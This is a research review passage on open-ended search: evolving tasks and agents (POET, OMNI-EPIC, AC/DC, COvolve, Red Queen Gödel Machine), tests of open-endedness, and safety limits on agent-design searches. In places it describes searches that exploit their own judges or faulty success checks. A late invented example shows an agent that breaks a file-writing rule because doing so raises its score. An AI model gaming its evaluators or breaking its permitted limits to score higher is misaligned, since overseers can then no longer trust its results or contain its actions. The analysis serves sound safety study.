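The lower limit of 50 admits courses that no walker can finish yet, as long as at least one can make some progress. An earlier algorithm that evolved mazes along with maze-solvers kept a maze only if some solver could already get through it, so it discarded mazes that solvers could have learned to solve with a little training.

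The researchers tested whether POET's courses could be learned directly by training new walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved. They trained five times per course with the same training method. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. The objective is deceptive here because a walker that tries to jump loses points until it can jump well.

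A gentler control began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course. It often solved the easiest targets but fell well short of the harder ones. It received as much training as POET had used on the target's direct ancestors. This leaves out the training POET used on branches that led elsewhere, which would also have been needed by anyone who wanted only the target. The objection about the Picbreeder skull also applies to both comparisons, because the researchers chose courses that POET had already happened to solve. They acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance.

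The evidence for moving walkers between courses doesn't have this weakness. Three runs of POET with transfer switched off solved no courses in the hardest category, while all three normal runs solved some. In one normal run, a walker learned to cross flat ground on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump, and later moved the upright walker back to the flat course. It eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. The kneeling walker still didn't stand up after another 3,000 rounds of training on flat ground alone.

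POET could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it could never have invented a door or a ball. *Enhanced POET*, a 2020 sequel, lists this narrow range of problems and the lack of a general measure of progress among the factors that limited the original.

### Asking a model what is interesting

Widening the range of tasks creates a new problem, because most of what an agent could learn is not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that endlessly rearranges cutlery in slightly different ways. A common method chooses tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate is changing. It finds tasks of the right difficulty, but it also counts learning each new cutlery arrangement as progress. Formulas for novelty have a similar flaw, since an agent can satisfy them with trivial differences.

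OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting to learn next, given the tasks the agent already does well. The agent then practises the tasks with high learning progress, but the search multiplies the weight of any task the model labels boring by 0.001.

The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 1,023 that the agent could never complete and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. They ran each method ten times, and the table gives medians.

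| How the search chose tasks | Learned, out of 105 possible tasks | Learned, out of 15 interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The model's judgement clearly helped the search, almost as much as the researchers' own list of interesting tasks did. But the boring tasks were easy to recognise. The model mostly had to spot repetition, which it managed even when the researchers disguised repeats as synonyms or combinations of other tasks. An open-ended search would need a way to predict which of two quite different tasks will prove more useful later, and this experiment didn't test that.

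### Writing environments as code

OMNI chose its Crafter tasks from a list that people had written. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write the tasks and their environments. It keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, retrieves similar ones, and prompts the model for a new task that is interesting and learnable. The model then writes Python code for the simulated world, the rewards and a check for success. Another model call compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and rejects the new task if it adds nothing.

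An agent that passes through this process trains by reinforcement learning, starting from the network that solved the most similar task. In one run, a robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system proposed a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross that one too. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing. The robot learned 16 tasks in this run and failed 6.

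A longer run produced 200 varied tasks, from kicking balls at moving targets to retrieving objects from several rooms. It skipped training and assumed every task was solvable, so it shows the range of tasks the model can generate but not whether a robot could learn them.

Faldor and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the archive of tasks, the system generated less varied tasks, and agents solved fewer new ones. Removing the judgement of interestingness had similar effects. The researchers report both results as significant, but they measured variety in only three runs per method, too few for an exact rank test to give p < 0.05. They also used a model to decide whether a solved task was new, which favours a system that uses such a model to select its tasks.

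The success checks were a greater weakness. Fifty people judged whether robots had completed their tasks, and their verdicts matched the code's 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would disagree with about 6 of the 22 verdicts in the run described above. A wrong verdict also harms later tasks, because the system builds them on tasks it has marked as learned.

### Tasks for language models

Language models can also generate tasks for agents built on language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that write questions for web search, explore unfamiliar software to find out what a user could do with it, or turn records of past repairs into new programming problems. Many of these systems train the model's weights. Ren and colleagues describe such training as slower than changing the scaffold, but more lasting and harder to undo.

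*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of one model and no training tasks. The first copy earns rewards for proposing tasks at the limit of what the second can do, and the second learns to solve them by calling software tools. Performance on tool-use benchmarks rose by 92.5% relative to the original model, so a score of 20%, for example, would become 38.5%. Performance was also higher than that of models trained on human-made examples in the same setting.

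Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) add archives in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system AC/DC, built at Sakana AI, keeps one archive of models and another of tasks. It creates a new model by blending the weights of two archived ones and adding small random changes. A larger model writes the tasks, each with an answer and a scoring program. It writes a harder version of a task if the archived models mostly pass it, and an easier version if they mostly fail. AC/DC records which tasks each model solves and favours models that differ from better-performing ones, much as quality-diversity search does.

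The researchers then chose groups of models that together solved the most generated tasks, and tested them on standard benchmarks. They counted a question as covered if any model in the group answered it correctly. Groups of eight covered 10.2% more on average than one much larger model, but they had eight attempts at each question to the larger model's one. In a fairer comparison, where a single ordinary model also had eight attempts, the evolved groups' average lead was only 2.0%, and it fell to 0.4% when one of the four model families was excluded. So the generated tasks led to models with somewhat broader abilities, but for most families, asking one model repeatedly gave much the same coverage.

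### Can an archive of scaffolds have its own tasks?

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, come close to combining generated tasks with an archive of designs while leaving the model's weights alone. GPT-5.2 writes both sides as Python programs: levels, such as mazes with locked doors, and policies that try to solve them. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several variants of the latest policy, and the system keeps the one that does best on the newest level.
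2. The system tests every stored policy on every stored level.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate on its worst level.
4. The model writes several new levels, and the system keeps the one on which this mixture does worst.

Suppose an old policy solves level A 90% of the time and level B 20% of the time, while a new one solves A 30% of the time and B 80%. Using only the new policy gives a worst case of 30%. Picking between them at random for each attempt, with a 5/12 chance of the old policy and a 7/12 chance of the new one, gives 55% on both levels. The old policy is therefore worth keeping even if the search never modifies it again. Sygkounas and colleagues found that their system forgot how to solve earlier levels when it kept only the latest policy, and that the mixture was essential to prevent this.

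These policies are small programs that plan a route or steer a car, and they don't call a foundation model. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves full agents. It extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine by letting the agents that evaluate other agents evolve too. The search freezes one evaluator for a period, then replaces it if a rival agrees better with a fixed set of known verdicts. After a replacement, it erases any scores that depended on the old evaluator, since they aren't comparable with new ones.

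On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, this search added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best agent passed 82.1% of tasks the search had not used, compared with 75.0% for the version with a fixed evaluator. If each percentage comes from 112 independent attempts, which would fit the published figures, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors.

In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues changed the task during the search. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. After the first period, the search put an obstacle in the robot's path and gradually made it larger. The researchers then tested whether the reward functions could teach jumping. All five searches with the obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. If the obstacle made no difference and eight of the ten searches succeeded, all five searches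 with the obstacle would be among the successes 22% of the time. The average jumping score also rose, from 0.306 without the obstacle to 0.365 with it.

| System | Are tasks generated? | What does it store? | Do weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Yes, by random changes to courses | Courses, each with its walker | Yes |
| OMNI-EPIC | Yes, by a language model | Tasks and the networks that solved them | Yes |
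| AC/DC | Yes, by a language model | Tasks and language models | Yes |
| COvolve | Yes, by a language model | Levels and small policy programs | No |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | No, but evaluators change, and one obstacle grows | Agents' code, including evaluators | No |
| DarwinX | No | Scaffolds | No |

None of these systems has a language model invent tasks for an archive of complete agent scaffolds. Cost is one likely reason. Every new task makes the archive's scores out of date, and running 41 agents once on a new SWE-bench task would cost about $240 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices. The Red Queen search saves money by retesting an old agent only when it returns to that agent.

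Researchers in the two fields also want different results. POET produced a specialist for each course, and a walker that could handle only high stumps was still a success. People who search for coding agents usually want one agent that works on any project. Generated tasks would be useful to them only if changes that help an agent solve strange new problems also help it with ordinary ones.

A search can also improve the scaffold that writes the tasks. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement for Frontier Reasoning Data Synthesis* (2026) does this while keeping the model fixed. Its system turns agents' failures on its problems into instructions for writing harder ones.

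### How generated tasks go wrong

POET's score limits exclude both trivial and impossible courses, but they depend on partial credit. A walker earns some points for getting part of the way, whereas a coding agent usually passes or fails. If every agent fails, the task may be impossible or only slightly too hard. When no model solves a task, AC/DC replaces it with the task it was derived from. Suppose 20 models each have an independent 1% chance of solving a new task. All of them would fail 82% of the time, so this filter would usually discard a task that is solvable but slightly too hard for the models.

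The danger is greater when a search rewards tasks that agents fail, as COvolve does, because a maze with no way out would always be rewarded. Sygkounas and colleagues wrote checks by hand to reject impossible mazes. For future work, they suggest basing the reward on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best result known to be possible. An impossible task has no regret because no agent can do better. But measuring regret requires a stronger agent or a known solution, and a search for the best agent yet may have neither.

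Faulty checks are harder to notice, and modern models still write them, though less often. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) had a model write a checking program for each of 30 file-management tasks before the search began. The programs agreed with the benchmark's official checks on 113 of 122 results that agents produced. When these programs guided the search, the number of tasks solved according to the official checks rose from 6 to 18 for GLM-5.2 and from 27 to 30 for Claude.

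Agreement of 93% is less reassuring on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts and the check misjudges 7.4% of both successes and failures, about 42% of the passes will be false, and the search will select for whatever produced them. Li and colleagues removed all three false passes that their weaker agent exposed, but they say the method needs an outside check to calibrate it, and a search that invents its own tasks would not normally have one.

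There are other ways to make checks more reliable. *EvoMCP* (2026) tests its checking programs on both positive and negative cases before using a new task for training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, improved the scaffold that writes such programs. Its results agreed with official verdicts better than those of seven other scaffolds on all four benchmarks scored by running code. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, point out that a fixed check loses its value as an agent's answers improve. Their system therefore evolves new checks, which must beat the current one on the same comparisons.

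A search can also drift away from anything people need, as one of the Red Queen experiments shows. Some agents wrote scientific papers and others reviewed them. AI judges accepted 21.8% of the papers by a writer from a search with fixed reviewers, and 38.8% of those by a writer from a search of similar cost with evolving reviewers. But one judge accepted 2% of the second writer's papers and another accepted 81%, so the result depends heavily on the judge. No human reviewers read the papers, and the experiment cannot show whether the papers became better science.

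Iacob and colleagues found and corrected one bias. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and matched the known verdicts 80% of the time. This remedy assumes that none of the AI-written papers deserved to be accepted, which would become a problem if the AI writers really improved. Checking reviewers against a fixed set of known verdicts is a more general safeguard. A search that generates tasks could similarly test its agents occasionally on problems that people chose.

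Such systems can also lose variety. Zong and colleagues list "diversity collapse" among their failures, along with agents that exploit their evaluators or adapt too closely to particular partners. AC/DC compares each proposed task with the three most similar ones and asks a model whether it is new enough. This catches near-copies, but it can't supply ideas that the task-writing model never proposes. Having several models write the tasks, which increased variety in the Core War experiment, might help more than a stricter filter.

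Generating tasks has not yet produced unlimited improvement. Zong and colleagues pooled results from many systems in which agents adapt to one another or to a changing environment. Performance rose in most settings, but it rose more slowly as the runs went on and approached a plateau.

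## How could one test whether an agent design search is open-ended?

A search may still be finding new designs after its scores plateau, even if those designs score no higher than earlier ones. A test of open-endedness therefore needs to measure, separately from scores, whether new and worthwhile designs keep appearing.

### A definition based on prediction

Hughes and colleagues give a formal version of their idea that an open-ended system keeps surprising an observer who can learn from it. The system produces items X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be agents in the order a search creates them. An observer who has seen the first t items predicts a later item, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. E stands for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

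- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A sequence is novel if, from any fixed point in it, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict. It is learnable if an observer who has seen more of it can better predict what is still to come.

The table gives the prediction error, in bits, for three invented sequences and an observer who knows how each one works. The first sequence repeats the letters A, B, C. The second is a series of fair coin flips. The third is a growing family of programs, in which each program is the previous one plus a new line picked at random from four options. The error is 0 bits for a certain and correct prediction, 1 bit for a one-in-two guess and 2 bits for a one-in-four guess.

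| Sequence | Item 10, after seeing 5 | Item 20, after seeing 5 | Item 20, after seeing 8 | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating letters | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Coin flips | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Growing programs | 10 | 30 | 24 | Yes |

An observer soon has nothing left to learn from the repeating letters, and watching more coin flips doesn't help predict the next one. An observer who has seen five of the programs knows the first five lines of program 20 and must guess the other 15. Programs further ahead are harder to predict, but seeing more programs makes prediction easier.

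The new lines in this example don't have to do anything useful. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object more generally that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring the least information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving in a way that makes this amount grow in proportion to time.

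### The choice of observer

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a system that designs aircraft to show that open-endedness depends on the observer. An engineering student would find the designs both novel and learnable, so the system is open-ended for the student. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find every design novel but learn nothing from them, or for an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace, who might find nothing new.

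Once someone has fixed the observer, the answer is a measurable fact, so the definition is not arbitrary. But the choice of observer matters a great deal for agents, because an observer predicting an agent's source code will meet endless new variable names and comments, which an observer predicting which tasks the agent solves will ignore. Hughes and colleagues require the measure of error to be fixed before anyone looks at the system, which prevents researchers from picking whichever observer gives the answer they want.

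The observer's time is also limited, so it is useful to distinguish systems that are open-ended forever from those that are open-ended only up to some time horizon. An example of the second kind is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. It kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

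The definition is hard to apply literally to an archive. Learnability requires every additional item to improve every later prediction, but an agent on one branch of a family tree may not help predict the next agent on another. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which more history only has to be unlikely to make predictions worse. The definition's averages also require several runs of the same search, which are expensive.

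### Activity statistics and shadow runs

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated worlds of evolving organisms, were working on such tests long before language models. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to each component of a system, such as each genotype (an organism's inherited code). The counter rises by one for every time step in which the component exists, on the theory that useful components last longer. They then track three statistics:

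- diversity, the number of components present;
- mean activity, the average value of the counters;
- new activity, which measures the flow of components that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

Useless components can also last for a while by luck. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues run a neutral "shadow" of the simulation. It has the same mutation rate, and births and deaths happen at the same times as in the real run, but the organisms that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Since nothing in the shadow survives by being well adapted, only activity above the shadow's level counts as evidence of adaptation.

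One of the systems tested was Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate. At very high or very low mutation rates, Echo did no better than its shadow run. At moderate rates, and with enough interaction between agents, useful new genotypes kept appearing but diversity stayed within a limit. Only the fossil record, including one dataset of 7,111 families of organisms, showed diversity growing without an apparent limit. The comparison between Echo and the fossil record is somewhat uneven, because recent fossils are easier to find than old ones and the fossil record has no shadow run.

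The Darwin Gödel Machine never deletes a working agent, so an agent's age would be useless as a counter. It would make more sense to treat each tool or workflow as a component and count how many later agents inherit it. Researchers could then build a simple shadow with almost no effort by keeping the order in which the agents appeared and redrawing each one's parent at random. Suppose a tool first appears in the tenth agent of an archive that grows to 40, and every descendant keeps it. With random parents, three later agents would inherit the tool on average, and ten or more would do so about 5% of the time. A tool that reached ten later agents would therefore have spread further than it usually would by chance.

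But a useless tool can also spread because it happens to be in a good agent. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, deal with this by removing each part of a genome in turn and counting only the parts whose loss makes the organism less fit. They also offer an alternative to the shadow run, a filter that counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. They then take four measurements of the components that remain:

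- **Change:** how many were absent at the previous checkpoint.
- **Novelty:** how many have never appeared at any earlier checkpoint.
- **Complexity:** the largest number of useful parts in any one of them.
- **Ecology:** how varied the population is, which is highest when many types are equally common.

A population that alternates between two old forms changes without producing anything new, and even one that keeps producing new forms does not grow in complexity if they all stay the same size. Distinguishing change, novelty and growth in complexity would be useful for agents too, since a search could keep replacing one editing tool with another without ever producing an agent that can do more.

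### Enhanced POET's count of new challenges

POET invents obstacle courses along with the walkers that cross them. *Enhanced POET* introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, as a measure suited to searches that create their own tasks. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy for any walker produced so far in the run, including archived ones, and if some walker later solves it.

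The researchers also needed to tell whether two courses differ in a way that matters, so they compared how the courses rank the walkers. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, which gives them values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a course with tall stumps the order is reversed, so the values are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. A bumpy course that leaves the order unchanged is at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. This method needed 82% more computation than a hand-made measure to produce equally varied courses, but it requires no knowledge of stumps or gaps.

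The researchers ran the original and enhanced versions five times each, for 60,000 iterations. The two median counts rose at a similar rate at first. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still rising at the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. VentureBeat reported final totals of 175 courses against roughly 85 and called the difference an order of magnitude, but 175 is about twice 85. The researchers base their argument on the shapes of the curves, not on those totals.

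The count could rise through easy variations alone, so the researchers repeated the original POET experiment's two controls, direct training and training on gradually harder obstacles, on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. Given the same amount of computation as POET, both methods solved some early courses but did far worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

The researchers blame the original's plateau on its narrow range of obstacles. The enhanced version used small neural networks to draw terrain of almost any shape. It also had a new measure of novelty and a better rule for moving walkers between courses, so comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of the terrain. The researchers expect even the enhanced version to run out of courses a walker could physically cross.

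### A test for an archive of agents

These measures suggest a test in five parts. Its thresholds are judgement calls, so researchers should fix them before the search begins.

| Question | Data | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Do competent agents keep behaving in new ways? | Five runs of each agent on a set of tasks the search never uses | Agents keep appearing that differ from every earlier competent agent by more than repeat runs of one agent usually differ |
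| Do agents solve new kinds of task? | A growing supply of tasks, sorted into kinds in advance | New kinds keep appearing on which an agent solves at least five of ten fresh tasks and no earlier agent solves more than one |
| Does this continue as the budget grows? | Both counts, recorded throughout long runs | A curve with no limit, fitted to the first half of a run, predicts the second half better than a curve with a limit |
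| Does selection contribute? | Five normal searches and five that choose parents at random, with the same model, tasks and budget | The normal searches find clearly more new kinds of task |
| Can an outsider learn from the archive and still be surprised? | Forecasts of agents' results by a model that takes no part in the search | Errors grow for agents further ahead and shrink when the forecaster has seen more agents |

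The novelty count has to exclude incompetent agents because agents can fail in endless different ways. A reasonable minimum is that an agent does at least as well as the starting agent when retested. Researchers would also need to allow for differences in success rates, since some distance measures make weak agents look more varied than they are.

Testing agents on fresh tasks guards against lucky successes. If 40 agents each have a 5% chance of solving a task, at least one will solve it 87% of the time, but the chance that one such agent solves five or more of ten fresh tasks is below 1 in 10,000. Sorting tasks into kinds is harder, though Enhanced POET's ranking method could help, because a group of tasks that ranks existing agents in a new order probably tests something different. Each ranking would need many tasks, because otherwise noise would reorder agents that are equally good.

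The rule about curves follows advice from Dolson and colleagues, who warn against judging by eye whether a line has levelled off. They point to a laboratory experiment in which bacteria have evolved for more than 60,000 generations, and in which a curve with no upper limit best describes the growth in fitness. A short run can't distinguish the two kinds of curve. In this invented example, one count approaches a limit of 30 and the other grows with the square root of the number of rounds:

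| Rounds | Count with a limit, 30n / (n + 40) | Count without a limit, 10√(n / 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 15 | 14 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 800 | 29 | 63 |

The counts are the same after 80 rounds, but after 800 one is more than twice the other. Even a long run supports claims only about budgets no larger than the one it used.

Random selection is an important control because a language model can produce new designs from what it learned in training, whichever parent it modifies. With five searches of each type, the chance that every normal search would beat every random one by luck is 1 in 252. Lange and colleagues made a related comparison in ShinkaEvolve, where favouring better programs as parents beat random search. But they measured scores, and a search can score higher while finding fewer new designs.

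The forecaster should be separate from the search because a search can learn to exploit its own judge. For example, it would see the first 20 agents' results and give the probability that each later agent solves each task in the test set. Researchers would repeat this after 40 agents and after 80. Some error is unavoidable because agents' results vary between runs, and repeat runs of the same agents would show how much error to subtract. Using forecasters of different abilities would show how much the answer depends on the forecaster.

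### How the published searches would do

The published agent searches, as run, could not pass this test. Most use a fixed set of tasks, which limits how many new tasks a search can solve. In one search with Group-Evolving Agents, the agents had together solved all 60 Polyglot tasks, after which no new design could have raised the count.

A search can be open-ended even if scores have a maximum. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment where every reward is 0 or 1 but an agent can keep using more information to raise its average reward. They also prove that this is impossible when the number of possible actions is finite. Picking one of 1,024 actions, for example, never requires more than 10 bits of information. Their theorems concern simple repeated choices, but similar reasoning applies to a fixed benchmark. An agent that stored a correct repair for each of 60 tasks would score 100%, so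 reaching any score on those tasks requires no more information than the 60 repairs contain.

The runs are also short, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examines 121 runs of systems that evolve programs, and a typical run had 100 iterations and produced about 100 programs. POET tried to create new courses once every 150 iterations, so the original version made about 130 attempts before it levelled off. If both versions had been stopped after 80 attempts, the original would have looked much like the other version, even though only the original was about to stall.

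*PACEvolve* (2026) describes a failure in longer program searches called mode collapse, in which the model keeps making small refinements, stops exploring and stagnates. The paper draws on more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each. These experiments did not search for agents, but they are a reason to doubt that an 80-round trend would continue.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in *Hyperagents*. They list its fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation methods as limitations, and say that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". *SelfSearch* avoids one limitation by searching without a task score, instead asking the model for changes that make the agent more capable or reliable. But it still judges the resulting agents on SWE-bench Verified, which cannot show whether they have learned to do kinds of work it leaves out.

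Failing to pass is not evidence that these searches have stopped finding new designs. Some of the necessary data may already exist. The archives' family trees and records of solved tasks would be enough to run a simple shadow and count new behaviour over 80 rounds, but with only one run of each agent, the results would be very noisy.

### A matter of degree or of mechanism?

One reply is that no finite experiment could show that a search will produce novelty forever, so open-endedness should be a matter of degree. Dolson and colleagues prefer a continuum to a yes-or-no classification, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems between static models and fully open-ended agents. A continuum is a sensible way to compare systems, but a claim about degree needs a measurement, such as how many new kinds of task a search still finds per round after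 1,000 rounds. A small degree of open-endedness also gives little reason to hope that a search will keep going far beyond what its designers imagined.

Another reply is that "open-ended" describes the search mechanism rather than the results of a particular run. *Enhanced POET* calls its algorithm "arguably unbounded" and attributes any eventual halt to the world of obstacle courses. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, similarly base their claim of open-endedness on their agent's ability to rewrite its own instructions. They ran their search for 100 steps on fixed sets of optimisation problems, where scores cannot exceed 1.

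A mechanism that could produce anything may still produce very little. Typing random characters could eventually produce every possible program, but nobody would use it to design agents. More demanding accounts of the mechanism exist. Hughes and colleagues summarise four conditions that Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution:

- Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
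- New individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
- The way the system represents individuals must not limit how complex they can become.

Soros tested the first three conditions in Chromaria, a simulated world where coloured circles can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colour. Each circle that settles changes the colours around it, which creates places for new kinds of circle. When she removed the conditions, she found strong evidence that continued change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all three.

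The Darwin Gödel Machine has a minimal criterion, which is that a child agent must be able to edit code, and its agents can become very complex programs. But a new agent does not create new ways to meet the criterion or change the tasks that later agents face. By this standard, the system lacks part of the mechanism for open-endedness, as well as evidence from long runs.

Researchers could also test the claim that an algorithm is unbounded and only its tasks are limited. They could run the same search on increasingly large and varied sets of tasks and record when it stops finding new behaviour. If it stopped later each time, the tasks were probably the limit. If it always stopped at the same point, the limit would be something else, perhaps a foundation model that keeps proposing the same kinds of change.

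## How can limits be placed on a search that is meant to surprise?

People run open-ended searches to find designs they could not have specified, so they also cannot list every bad result in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this a tension between creativity and control. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that could make weapons more effective. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which seems likely to slow progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best balance.

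An archive has the same problem. A strict limit keeps out harmful designs, but it may also keep out stepping stones to good ones.

Control over such a search is also indirect, because the designer sets up conditions that might lead to the desired result, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy. Biological evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans who use birth control. The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia severely damaged ecosystems and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve.

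### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What people must specify | When it acts | Effect on lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | A pass-or-fail test | Before a design enters the archive | A design that fails has no descendants |
| Penalty in the score | A measure of violations and a price for them | When the search scores a design | Offenders have fewer descendants, unless their gains outweigh the penalty |
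| Second objective | A measure of safety, but no price | When the search chooses parents | Safe, weak lineages survive alongside capable, unsafe ones |
| Restricted editable parts | Which parts agents may change | Before an edit takes effect | Lineages that depend on changing other parts never begin |
| Filter on generated tasks | A test that each task must pass | Before agents attempt the task | Designs that are good only at excluded tasks lose their advantage |
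| Human review | Who reviews which candidates, and when | Before a candidate becomes a parent or leaves the laboratory | Survival depends on the reviewers' judgement |

A minimal criterion can remove a lot of variety. In *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020), novelty search designed houses for a simulated world. It found about 181 novel houses on average with no minimum score, but 62 or 63 with a minimum of 0.1 or 0.2. But the average score without a minimum was 0.033, so many of the extra houses were probably very poor. The counts don't show whether the minimum also removed useful stepping stones.

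The criterion can also change during a search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a version in which the minimum starts at the lowest possible score and can only rise, so strange early designs have a chance to reproduce. A safety limit could similarly tighten as agents become more capable and able to do more damage.

Penalties are less strict, but an agent can gain more by breaking a rule than the penalty takes away. Suppose a search subtracts 20 points from the score of any agent that breaks a rule. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's selection formula, an agent that solves 50% of tasks would then have the weight of one that solves 30%, or about a quarter of its original weight. But if breaking the rule raised its score by 25 points, it would still end up 5 points ahead. A second objective, like AgentBreeder's safety score, removes the need to choose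 the size of a penalty, but it doesn't exclude unsafe designs. The most capable design is always on the Pareto front, however unsafe it is.

Restricting what agents can edit may do little harm to the search. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues usually prevented agents from changing the parent selection rule, but in one experiment they let agents rewrite it, starting from random selection. The best agents' average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the fixed, human-designed rule. With five runs of each version, none of the differences was statistically significant. There is therefore no sign that protecting the rule made the search worse, although a longer search might find a better rule.

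Filters on tasks work best when people can say exactly what makes a task useless, as with AC/DC's rule against tasks that no model solves and POET's limits on difficulty. In AC/DC, Dai and colleagues also reject models that produce gibberish, because random text could occasionally match a correct answer. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* explains that in its maze-based predecessor, two evolving populations set each other's minimal criterion. Such shifting criteria suit difficulty, which should change as agents improve, but a safety test that shifted with the agents could weaken without anyone noticing.

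Human review requires the least foresight, since a reviewer can object to something nobody had thought to forbid. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) combines human choices with automated search. Ecoffet and colleagues report that such work made search more efficient, and they suggest studying whether it can also make the results safer. They warn that human input can be too expensive at scale and suggest training models to predict people's preferences. For a run like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, which produced 80 agents in two weeks, people would only have to review about six agents a day, but judging what each code change might lead to would be harder than keeping up with the number.

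All these methods are easier to use when people can state the limit precisely. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) uses a form of MAP-Elites to arrange objects around a robot. Every layout must keep the objects inside the workspace, apart from one another and far enough from the robot's starting position, all of which a program can check by measuring distances. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting whether a coding agent will behave well on a task it has never seen.

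### When a rejected design has better descendants

In this invented example, agents may write files only inside the project they are repairing. Agent A solves 30% of tasks and often can't run a project's tests because software packages are missing. In round 1, its child B learns to install them and solves 38%, but breaks the rule by installing them across the whole system. The idea in round 2 is to install packages in a temporary folder inside the project, which also prevents clashes between package versions.

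| What the search does with B | Parent in round 2 | Result of the new idea | Best acceptable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards it | A | No change, because A installs nothing | A, 30% |
| Stores it but never uses it as a parent | A | No change | A, 30% |
| Stores it separately and allows it to be a parent | B | C obeys the rule and solves 41% | C, 41% |

Storing B unused gives the same result as discarding it, but researchers can still study it, restart from it if they decide that the rule was too strict, or let other agents learn from its successful attempts. The search can also recognise an identical design later and avoid testing it again.

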